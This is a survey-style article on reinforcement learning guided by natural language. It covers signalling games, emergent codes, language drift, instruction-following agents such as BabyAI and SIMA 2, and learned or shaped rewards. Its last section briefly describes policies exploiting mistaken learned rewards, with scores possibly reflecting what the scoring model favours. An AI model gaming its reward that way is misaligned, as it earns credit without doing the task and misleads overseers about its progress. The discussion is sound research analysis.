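# Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language and the Grounding of Emergent Agent Languages

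## How agents come to have a language, and what grounding it means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that brought more. Text written by people can shape an agent, whether it is an instruction that sets the agent's goal, a manual for the game it plays, or the large body of general writing from which a language model learns. Agents that must cooperate can also send messages to each other. If communicating brings reward, they may develop their own code, called an emergent language. Its symbols had no meaning beforehand, and people usually cannot read it.

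*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) reviews the work on human text. It lists things that text could tell an agent, including a goal ("go to the door on the far side of the room"), a constraint ("avoid the scorpion") and a fact ("scorpions are fast"). The agent can't use this information until it has grounded the words, which means connecting them with things in its world, such as "scorpion" with a particular moving object.

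Emergent languages need a different kind of grounding, one that connects their symbols to the words people use. The symbols already correspond to something in the agents' world, since otherwise the agents would get no reward from using them. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024), a survey of 181 publications, describes communication with people, and not only between agents, as a fundamental goal of the field. Training by reward does not guarantee this, because a message can do everything the agents need and still mean nothing, or something different, to a person.

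### Learning from reward and learning from examples

At each step, the agent observes a state (such as the position on a board or the picture on a screen), picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. A neural network usually computes this probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step it takes to arrive. For an agent that speaks, the actions include words, so its policy also gives the probability of each word it could say next.

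Many experiments on invented languages train the speaker with REINFORCE, a rule that goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial the rule changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(a|s)

Here r is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. Suppose a speaker sees a blue box, gives each of four messages a probability of one quarter, and sends "ba". The baseline is one quarter, the success rate of blind guessing. If the listener picks the blue box, r − b is ¾ and "ba" becomes more likely for blue boxes. If the listener picks something else, r − b is −¼ and "ba" becomes less likely. Single updates are noisy, but Williams proved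 that on average they move the weights in a direction that raises expected reward.

Supervised learning from human examples uses almost the same arithmetic as REINFORCE. The training data pair each situation with what a person said in it, such as a picture with its caption, and every update makes the person's next word more probable given the picture and the words before it. Under REINFORCE, the agent picks the word itself, and the reward determines whether that word's probability goes up or down. Human examples therefore carry information about which word people use, while a reward for finishing the task carries information only about which word worked.

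### The signalling game

It is an old puzzle how words could come to have meanings without anyone deciding on them. Words seem to mean what they do by convention, yet people cannot agree on a first language without already having a language to agree in. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling what to call a cow, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). The philosopher David Lewis argued in his 1969 book *Convention* that no such meeting is necessary. He began with simple cases like Paul Revere's lanterns, where one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*.

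Lewis's signalling game is a simple model of how agents come to share a language. *Convention for One* (2026) describes the smallest version, which has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. The speaker sees the state and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and acts. Both get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. Each player has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs of rules, and exactly two of those pairs always succeed. One uses signal a for state 1 and signal b for state 2, and the other swaps the signals. The two work equally well, as long as both players use the same one.

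The game also has outcomes in which the agents don't communicate. If the speaker's signals have nothing to do with the state, the listener does best to ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by making them informative. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes this "babbling equilibrium" as one of the obstacles agents must get past before they have any language. This is a practical risk because two untrained networks start out close to babbling.

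Most experiments use a variant, the referential game, in which the speaker describes a target and the listener has to find it among other candidates. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), both agents see the same two photographs, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener, who sees the photographs in random order, picks one, and both agents receive 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE trained both networks with 50,000 updates on batches of these games, using success as the only supervision. This is a form of self-play, in which agents improve by interacting for reward with each other or with copies of themselves. Self-play avoids the expense of collecting human data about the messages, but it also means that no person takes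 part while the symbols acquire their uses.

### Symbols and vectors

The agents in these games send discrete messages, each made of one or more symbols from a finite set. They could instead send continuous vectors, which are lists of real numbers, and these are often easier to train with when the only goal is coordination. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain the difference through two early systems, DIAL and RIAL. In DIAL the channel is continuous. A small change in the vector leads to a small change in the listener's error, so backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight contributed to an error, can run from the listener through the message into the speaker. The speaker therefore gets detailed feedback on how its message should have differed. In effect, the two agents form one large network with the message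 as an inner layer.

RIAL agents communicate with discrete symbols. A small change to the speaker's weights either leaves the symbol unchanged or replaces it with another, so backpropagation has no gradient to follow across the channel. Each agent has to treat the other as part of its environment and learn only from the shared reward. People learning to talk to each other are in a similar position, since they can't see inside each other's heads. Discrete symbols are also the natural choice for connecting the agents' language to a human one, since human languages consist of discrete units too.

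Some training methods get around the jump. Lowe and colleagues train one of their speakers with a technique that sends symbols forward but uses a smooth approximation of them to compute the update. The listener may also learn from more than a bare reward. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) describes a common arrangement in which REINFORCE trains the speaker and ordinary backpropagation trains the listener, which is possible because the correct object is known during training. These methods speed up learning, but the error they pass back is still the error in finding the target and carries no information about what a person would have called it.

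### Twenty-four codes for four objects

*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) and four messages (aa, ab, ba and bb). A code assigns one message to each object. Different objects may share a message, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible codes.

Suppose that all four objects are equally common and that the listener always chooses among all four. If a code has only three different messages, even the best listener picks the right object only three times in four on average. If it has one message for everything, the listener is right one time in four. The 232 ambiguous codes therefore earn less than full reward, while the remaining 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes, which give each object its own message, all earn full reward.

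Eight of the 24 are compositional, because each letter position has its own attribute. The first letter can give the colour and the second the shape, or the reverse. Either letter can stand for blue, and either can stand for box, so these three two-way choices give eight combinations. The remaining sixteen are holistic: they name every object uniquely but without a consistent rule for both letters. Ren and colleagues note that success in the game cannot distinguish the two groups.

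Suppose the listener is replaced by a person who already holds one of these codes as a convention. The table shows what happens with three codes that agents might have settled on.

| | Code 1 (the person's own) | Code 2 (compositional, colour letters exchanged) | Code 3 (holistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | aa | ba | ba |
| Blue circle | ab | bb | ab |
| Red box | ba | aa | aa |
| Red circle | bb | ab | bb |
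| Objects right, agent listening | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Objects right, person listening | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Code 2 has the same structure as the person's own code, but the person gets every object wrong with it. The person does better with Code 3, which is less orderly, but only by luck. Across all 24 codes, the person finds one object in four on average, no better than guessing. The average is the same for the eight compositional codes. Only one of the 24 codes fully matches the person's, and training on reward cannot favor it because all 24 earn the same reward.

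Larger worlds make the odds far worse. The smallest setting in the experiments of Ren and colleagues has two attributes with eight values each, and messages of two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. Their formulas give about 10⁸⁹ unambiguous codes for this setting, of which about three billion are compositional and only one matches a given human convention.

Training may produce some codes more often than others. Ren and colleagues found that networks learn compositional codes faster than unstructured ones, and experimenters can use this to get orderly languages. But there is no reason for a network with random initial weights to learn "a for blue" more easily than "b for blue", so a preference for order can narrow the 24 codes to eight but can't determine which of the eight the agents will use.

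Training with a human partner or learning from human examples can single out one of the 24 codes. With a human partner, the reward depends on that person's convention, so the codes no longer score alike. Lowe and colleagues note that this is expensive and slow, because people must keep supplying new interactions as the agent's policy changes. With human examples, three labelled objects are enough to identify the code in the small world, and two can be enough if the learner already assumes a compositional code. Lowe and colleagues describe combining examples with self-play as a search for a language that must both agree with the human data and earn high reward. When the data cover only part of the language, self-play has to fill in the rest, and how well it does so must be tested experimentally.

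### Staying close to human language

Ordinary text is the largest source of human examples of real languages. A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next word from a large amount of this text, so it already has a policy for speaking. In an example from Luketina and colleagues, the model gives "get the green apple from the tree behind the house" a higher probability than the same sentence with "apple" and "tree" swapped. An agent that starts from such a model does not have to invent a language, but further training for reward can move its language away from human usage, a problem called language drift.

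The usual brake is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the pretrained one. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the agent gives a message and the probability the reference model gives it, and averages this over the messages the agent produces. It is zero when the two models agree completely. The number β sets the price: a high β keeps the agent near the reference model at some cost in reward, and a low one leaves it free to wander. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use a KL divergence to define drift itself, measured from human language and averaged over what people would write. They treat the human distribution as fixed but unknown, since nobody can compute it. In practice a reference model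 has to stand in for it.

Which aspects of language the penalty preserves depends on the reference model's input. Suppose an agent receives a picture of a dog and must output "dog" or "cat", while the reference model handles only text and finds the two words equally likely. The divergence is 0.37 whether the agent gives "dog" or "cat" a probability of 0.9, so the penalty discourages broken English but not swapping the two nouns. This is consistent with what Lazaridou and Baroni report of an early attempt to constrain agents with a model of English text. The messages were fluent and grammatical, but nothing prevented the agents from using "dogs" for cats. If the reference model also receives the picture and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0 for an agent that does the same and 1.76 for an agent that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9.

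## What surveys of reinforcement learning informed by language cover

In their 2019 survey, Luketina and colleagues start from two weaknesses of learning by reward alone. An agent that begins with no knowledge may need millions or billions of interactions to learn a task, and its skill often fails to carry over to a slightly different one. People adapt to new situations much faster because they already have expectations about how the world works, some of which their language reflects. Luketina and colleagues therefore want agents to learn from text as well as from reward. They expect this to help most where trials are scarce or expensive and where people can easily put what they know into words.

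Knowledge can transfer from text to a task because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. A model trained on a lot of text gives "scorpion" and "spider" similar vectors, since both appear near words like "venomous". A program that has learned to file documents about spiders under "arachnids" can then do the same with documents about scorpions, even if none were in its training data. An agent that has learned to avoid spiders might avoid scorpions for the same reason. But the vectors only relate words to other words, and Luketina and colleagues regard grounding as a significant research problem that better text models alone will not solve.

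### Keys, skulls and two distinctions

Luketina and colleagues sort the field by two distinctions and illustrate both with a video game that has ladders, ropes, keys and skulls.

In language-conditional reinforcement learning, language is part of the task. One example is a game instruction that begins "Go down the ladder and walk right immediately" and then directs the player past a conveyor belt and a yellow rope. In language-assisted reinforcement learning, text makes learning easier, but the agent could solve the task without it. One example is a set of notes on the game's objects: a key opens a door of the same colour, and the player should jump over rolling skulls but walk under bouncing ones. An agent without the notes could learn the same things by losing many lives.

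The other distinction is where the text comes from. The instruction and the notes are task-dependent because they are about this particular game. Task-independent text is general writing, such as the example's scattered sentences about locks and keys. A language model trained on such sentences could lead the agent to expect that a key opens something before it has ever played.

The two distinctions can be combined in any way, as the table shows. Its entry for general text in a language-conditional task adapts another example from the survey, in which an agent that can follow "fetch a stick" must handle "grab a stick and come back".

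| | Language-conditional | Language-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Text about this game | An instruction to go down the ladder and walk right | A note that a key opens a door of its own colour |
| General text | Pretrained word vectors that help an agent follow "grab the key" when it has only met "fetch the key" | Sentences about locks and keys that suggest what a key is for |

A task is language-conditional if the agent earns reward only by following the instruction. Luketina and colleagues place a task closer to language-assisted learning if the game's own reward comes too rarely to learn from and following the instruction only earns extra reward along the way.

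A high score is stronger evidence of understanding when an agent must follow varied instructions, because the agent loses reward when it misreads them. An agent given a manual might play perfectly without understanding any of it, so experimenters need to compare it with an agent that has no manual.

### The state of the field in 2019

On the language-conditional side, the survey covers agents that follow instructions, methods that turn instructions into reward functions, and environments that work through text, such as the adventure game *Zork*. On the language-assisted side are game manuals, descriptions of game characters, and policies that use language to organise their own behaviour. Luketina and colleagues observed five trends:

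- Studies of language-conditional learning outnumbered studies of language-assisted learning.
- More studies used text about the task than general text.
- Among the studies that used text about the task, only a handful used unstructured description.
- Few studies used the structure of language to organise an agent's internal plans.
- Research on instructions still mostly used synthetic language and not human language.

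Programs generate synthetic instructions by filling in templates, such as "what colour is" followed by an object and a room. These sentences are easy to produce and let researchers control how hard the task is. They also make grounding easier than real language does, because the vocabulary is small and the agent gets several independent clues to what each word refers to. In human writing, a few words are very common and most are rare, so an agent has much less evidence about a typical word.

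Descriptive text is also difficult because most sentences in a manual or fan-made wiki have nothing to do with the player's situation at a given moment. The agent has to find the relevant ones before it can connect them with what it sees.

Luketina and colleagues called for agents that learn from text "in the wild", including strategy guides, how-to pages and general writing. In the long run, an agent might prompt a language model with "to open the door, I need to..." and get back "turn the handle". They also called for varied environments with real-world semantics, where objects behave roughly as they do in ordinary life and a microwave has a door that opens. They suggested house simulators and Minecraft, where players can build, and so talk about, an almost unlimited range of things. Learning from text in the wild partly depends on such environments, because text about microwaves doesn't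 help an agent in a world of coloured squares.

### Two separate literatures

The 2019 survey does not discuss languages that agents invent, although two of its authors, Jakob Foerster and Shimon Whiteson, had helped develop DIAL and RIAL. The closest example it covers is a system for playing a strategy game, in which one network writes natural-language instructions and another carries them out. Both networks learned by imitation, so they did not invent a code.

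Separate surveys, such as the one by Peters and colleagues, cover the languages that agents invent. Recent surveys still mostly treat these languages separately from reinforcement learning informed by natural language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 500 works but excludes multi-agent learning without language models, which includes most experiments on invented languages. This separation is awkward for research on language drift, which needs both literatures.

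### How later surveys redrew the field

Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how text becomes the state a policy acts on. The state has to contain everything from the past that matters for the next decision. In early dialogue systems, designers chose by hand what to keep, for example a fixed list of slots such as cuisine and price range. Later systems often used a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and condenses it into a vector. This saves designers work, but a person can no longer see what the agent has remembered. Madureira and Schlangen found no consensus on how to design these states, and some papers did not define theirs clearly. They asked for representations that people can interpret and that connect the text to the agent's environment.

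By 2024 large language models had become the usual source of text knowledge. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, kept the 2019 distinction between conditional and assisted learning but organised their survey by four roles a language model can play. In the key-and-skull game, an information processor could turn a player's loosely worded request into a fixed command such as "get key". A reward designer could score the agent's behaviour, or write code that gives points for approaching the key. A decision-maker could choose the next move, or narrow the choice to a few sensible ones. A generator could predict what happens when a skull reaches the player, or explain in English why the agent jumped.

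The explanations need particular caution because, as Cao and colleagues point out, their quality depends on how well the language model captures the policy's implicit logic. The model could generate a readable and sensible explanation for the jump, such as that the skull was rolling, when the policy was in fact reacting to something else on the screen.

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies by how they combine reinforcement learning and language models. In ten, reinforcement learning improves a language model. In another ten, a language model helps to train an agent for a task that is not about language. The remaining four combine a language model with an agent that was trained separately. These counts don't cover the whole field, because the survey excludes work that uses reinforcement learning only in the original training of a language model.

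That excluded area has since grown enormously, and the surveys of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about using reinforcement learning to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers this use from pretraining to reasoning, with most attention to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. It lists a score of 71.0 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early RLVR model, on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 for the baseline model DeepSeek-V3.

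The change affects what an agent's "world" is. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the usual formulation:

- The state is the prompt together with everything the model has written so far.
- The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
- The next state is the same text with that token added.
- The reward usually comes only at the end.

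An agent in the key-and-skull game that misreads "skull" will run into a skull, but a language model that uses a word oddly partway through a calculation is not penalized as long as its final answer passes the check. Training can also involve an outside world, as in the agentic setting that Zhang and colleagues describe, where the model can search the web or move through an environment and then has to deal with the result.

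*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when language takes effect. Language can define the task, guide the model while it works on one problem, or change the model's weights in training. The paper describes the 2019 survey as a study of language-conditioned policies in text-based environments. This description omits the half of the survey that covers language-assisted methods.

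Their own survey is useful for showing how much information training discards. A judge might comment, "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case." The most common form of training reduces this to a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and drops the reason. The model learns only which response was preferred, much as a speaker in a referential game learns only which symbol worked.

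### Which gaps have closed

Language-assisted work is no longer scarce for agents in games and robotics, where language models now supply rewards, goals and advice. Researchers there still use the 2019 distinction between language-assisted and language-conditional tasks, as *Select-to-Act* (2026) does in its account of earlier work. In reinforcement learning as a whole, the balance has probably shifted further towards language-conditional work, because when a language model trains on reward, its states and actions are both language, which makes the task language-conditional under the 2019 definition.

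The shortage of general text has ended. Any agent built on a pretrained language model draws on the large body of general text that the model was trained on, and Cao and colleagues define their field by the use of such models.

Researchers still partly neglect unstructured descriptions, and the success of general text may be one reason. According to *RealAppliance* (2025), earlier work on robots and home appliances relied on the common sense of large models instead of manuals, and that common sense rarely fits a particular machine. Some newer systems do read the manuals. In *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025), a robot succeeded 90% of the time on a blender, a water dispenser and an induction cooker, compared with 83% for a language model that chose the actions itself with the help of images. The test included only nine tasks, so the difference is weak evidence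 that the first approach works better.

Plans in natural language are now common, but they are still not reliable. Zhang and colleagues treat planning as one of the main abilities that reinforcement learning can train in a language model. But a good plan does not guarantee good actions. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) separates what agents appear to know from what they do, and finds that failure to act on knowledge was the main source of error for every strong system it tested.

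Researchers also still want richer environments. A survey from late 2025, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), is entirely about how to produce them. Yet realism may matter less than Luketina and colleagues expected. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes language models that trained in fictional worlds that a program generated from rules, and then performed well at searching for real information. The models probably already knew a good deal about the real world from pretraining, so they only had to learn how to search. Training on real Wikipedia pages still gave better results on questions about those pages.

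Synthetic language remains the norm in robotics. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examines the instructions used to train robots to act on images and language. RT-1, one of the largest datasets, has 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are different, and they use just 49 different words. By comparison, a collection of human-written requests to chatbots has more than 35,000 different words in about 42,000 sentences. Some repetition is natural, because a robot dataset records many attempts at the same command and a kitchen contains a limited number of objects. But this does not explain why fewer than 2% of the instructions contain negation, which gives robots almost no practice with requests like "give me the apple that is not rotten".

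Wanna and colleagues did not test how this affects the robots, but their data show how a robot could succeed without understanding its instructions. In RT-1, "banana" often occurs with "pick" and never with "move", so a robot can learn to pick up bananas while ignoring the verb. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) proposes having a model that sees the robot's camera image paraphrase the existing instructions. This would teach the robot more ways to say "pick up the banana", but the paraphrases keep the original task, so the robot would still never get an instruction to move one.

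## Instructions that set an agent's goal or reward

An agent that follows instructions needs a policy π(a|s, c), in which a network computes the probability of action a given the observation s and the instruction c. The same view of a room can then lead to different actions under "go to the red ball" and "open the door on your left".

### Combining a sentence with what the agent sees

In a typical design, a recurrent network turns the instruction into a vector. Another network processes the observation and computes features, which are numbers that indicate, for example, how strongly each part of the picture looks red or round. A common way to combine the two is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, which changes every feature by the rule

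new feature = (1 + γ) × old feature + β

The network uses the sentence to compute a separate γ and β for each feature. Under "go to the red ball", a γ of 1 would double a feature that responds to red, and a γ of −1 would remove one that responds to blue. Later layers turn the adjusted features into a probability for each action. Real features are rarely this tidy, but the network still comes to connect "red" with red things because doing so leads to better actions.

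*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how much training a policy of this kind needs. The world is a grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it, so it has a memory network. A program generates the instructions from a small grammar that allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ of them, such as "put a red ball next to the green box after you open the door". Another program, the verifier, checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction. If so, the agent receives a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for finishing sooner.

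The 19 levels add skills gradually. In the easiest level, the room contains a single object, so the agent can ignore the instruction. The hardest, BossLevel, uses the whole language and leaves some steps out of the instruction. For example, the agent may have to find a key for a locked door that the instruction never mentions.

The table shows the amount of training, in thousands, needed to reach 99% success on six levels. The demonstrations came from a hand-written bot that stood in for a human teacher.

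| Level | Task | Demonstrations (thousands) | Episodes of reinforcement learning (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach the red ball among grey boxes | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach the red ball among mixed objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | Reach whichever object the instruction names | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes identified by its location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
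| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Reach the named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

GoToLocal requires the same skills as GoToRedBall, but the agent must also understand the instruction. This roughly triples the training needed, whether the agent learns from demonstrations or from reward. Learning to understand instructions also transferred better than learning to navigate. Agents first trained on GoToLocal needed 183,000 to 216,000 demonstrations for the maze, while agents first trained in a maze with a single object, where the instruction made no difference, needed 444,000 to 602,000, more than agents with no earlier training.

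It is impractical for a person to demonstrate "go to the red ball" 50,000 times, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that teaching by real people would require at least a thousandfold improvement in data efficiency. Some of the inefficiency was due to the particular network, though. With a million demonstrations, the original agent succeeded in 77% of BossLevel missions. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three minor changes to the architecture, which also made reinforcement learning up to three times more efficient.

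### Learning the reward from examples

The BabyAI verifier can check every instruction because its designers defined what each one means. This is much harder for an instruction like "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which many arrangements satisfy. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, replaced the verifier with a second network, called a discriminator. It receives an instruction c and a picture of the world s, and outputs D(c, s), the estimated probability that s satisfies c. Training works as follows:

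1. The researchers supply examples, each pairing an instruction with a picture of a finished result. The examples don't show how to reach it.
2. The policy receives an instruction and acts. The states it visits go into a buffer, together with the instruction.
3. The discriminator learns to give the examples a high probability and the states in the buffer a low one. Its loss is −log D(c, s) for an example and −log(1 − D(c, s)) for a state from the buffer.
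4. The policy receives a reward of 1 in every state where D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 elsewhere. Reinforcement learning then updates it as usual.

At first the policy hardly ever succeeds, so counting all its states as failures is nearly correct. As the policy improves, more of the states in the buffer satisfy the instruction, and the discriminator learns to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the states the discriminator scored highest, since these were the most likely to be successes. Discarding 75% worked best. When they discarded fewer, the policy learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

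The first test had 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time and did equally well on instructions it had not seen in training. An agent with a programmed reward and an extra training task succeeded 99.9% of the time.

The researchers arbitrarily defined "north of" as the cell immediately above, not anywhere higher up. The agent could not have discovered this by moving blocks around. It learned the convention from the examples, but it needed many of them. With 8,000 examples it reached 60% success, and the best results required more than 100,000.

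The second test had no programmed reward. It used 36 instructions for arranging blocks into shapes, and people judged the results of 200 attempts. The agent built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid, but 24% of the time with eight, because the four blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

A learned reward can still be useful when the environment changes and the policy it trained does worse. When Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares immovable, success on instructions about them fell from 98% to 52%. The instructions still meant the same thing, so the researchers froze the discriminator that supplied the reward and used it to train the policy further, which raised success to 69.3%.

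### Extra reward for progress

Language can also help when a game's own reward comes too rarely. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) worked with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, collects keys and avoids skulls. They cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid people to write an instruction for each. They then trained a network to predict whether an instruction matched a clip's actions.

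While the agent plays, this network compares the instruction with the actions so far. Its score φ is the probability that they match minus the probability that they don't. At each step the agent receives an extra reward of

γ · φ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

where γ is the discount factor. If φ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and γ is 0.99, the agent gains 0.394. If φ then falls back to 0.2, it loses 0.402. The agent therefore can't collect endless reward by moving in and out of apparent obedience. Goyal and colleagues show that a policy that is best for the game's own reward is still best when this extra reward is added.

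That guarantee matters because the network's output is a very crude measure of whether the agent is following the instructions. The network receives only the fraction of time that the agent spent on each action, not the order of the actions or an image of the room. For "jump over the skull while going to the left", an agent that jumps left through an empty room could score well. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the method works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction.

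Over 500,000 steps, agents with the extra reward completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times without it. This is a gain of 69%, although the paper reports 60%. Language sped up learning significantly in 11 of the 15 tasks, slowed it in one and made no clear difference in three. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) later extended the method, and its agents completed 15 tasks in the same game more often on average than agents using the original method.

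### Instructions and descriptions

A mushroom expert might teach a beginner by telling them to pick a certain mushroom or by explaining that blue ones are poisonous. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of teaching in a simple model. The model has nine kinds of mushroom, each worth the sum of the values of its features, such as its colour and whether it has spots. The listener chooses from a patch of three. An instruction names one kind of mushroom to take, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

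If the listener will make H choices after hearing one sentence, the average value of the sentence is

(1/H) × its value in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × its value in an average patch

When the horizon H is 1, only the current patch matters, and the best instruction names the best mushroom in it. But only one in three new patches contains that kind of mushroom, and in the others the model's listener has to choose at random. A description such as "Blue is worth −2" may not identify the best mushroom in the current patch, but it helps whenever a patch contains a blue one. In simulations over all 84 possible patches, instructions did better when H was small, and descriptions did better as H grew. When H was large enough, the best speaker described a feature that made no difference in the current patch.

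A listener can learn more by asking why the speaker chose a sentence. An instruction to take a spotted red mushroom suggests that spots or redness are valuable, but the speaker may only have meant that this mushroom was the best of three poor ones. Sumers and colleagues therefore had their listener estimate the speaker's horizon and values together. In an experiment with people, their model predicted which sentences the speakers would choose, and the listener recovered what the speakers valued. The model assumes that both sides already know what the words mean, so it applies to an agent whose words are already grounded.

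### Following instructions in 3D worlds

The BabyAI agents began without any knowledge of English, as did SIMA 1, which Google DeepMind trained to play 3D video games. SIMA 1 could only follow instructions in the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. The SIMA Team (2025) built its successor, SIMA 2, on the language model Gemini. SIMA 2 sees the screen and writes its keyboard and mouse actions as text. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had an instruction and a function to check the result. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that this meant the red house. It could also follow instructions in French, though all its gameplay training was in English.

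SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which was not part of its gameplay training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the team's automatically checked tasks. They had learned a great deal about words in pretraining, but not how to connect those words to keyboard and mouse actions. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online*, an account of Google DeepMind's research on games, mentioned no version later than SIMA 2 (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026).

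General models have since become much better at this. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on a set of Minecraft instructions. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 82.7%, while the best policy trained specifically on games, the paper's own Script2Play, reached 69.6%. Script2Play is much smaller, with four billion parameters, but did better on combat, with 78.6% against 71.4%. Script2Play struggled in parts of the shooting game *Doom* where the instruction was only to kill enemies but the agent also had to look for ammunition and health.

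Stronger models can fill in far more than that. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided up the work and succeeded after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They acted by writing code and received the state of the game as text, so the run did not test whether they could play from the screen. It was also a single run on the Easy setting.

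### Language models as a source of reward

A language model can now replace Bahdanau and colleagues' discriminator without needing a separate collection of finished results. In one part of the SIMA 2 project, one Gemini model generated tasks and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game it had not previously been trained on. At first it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. Eventually it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

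A language model can also write a program that checks whether an instruction was carried out. Liu and colleagues had a coding agent build whole games, each with instructions, a scripted player and a verifier. The verifier read exact positions and events from the game instead of judging a video. Script2Play learned by imitating the scripted player's successful attempts. The verifiers only selected these demonstrations and did not supply reward. A faulty verifier would still have taught the wrong meaning by pairing an instruction with actions that did not carry it out.

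### Rewards that accept the wrong result

A policy trained on a learned reward tends to find whatever states that reward accepts, including ones that clearly don't satisfy the instruction. In Bahdanau and colleagues' block experiments, 20% to 50% of the rewards that the discriminator gave in the first 20 million steps were mistaken. They suspect that these mistakes helped by giving the policy easy rewards to learn from early on. The mistakes became rarer because the policy's own states kept entering the buffer as failures, so any wrong state that the policy exploited became a counterexample. But discarding the highest-scoring states weakens this correction, since states that the discriminator wrongly accepts also score highly. Bahdanau and colleagues had to tune the share of states they discarded for each task.

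The main difficulty with SIMA 2 in *ASKA* is knowing whether such mistakes happened. The model that supplied the reward also measured the improvement on the fixed tasks, so higher scores could partly mean that the agent had learned what that model scores highly. A separate test gives better evidence, because progress in it depended on the game's own rules. People told the trained agent how to advance through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2.

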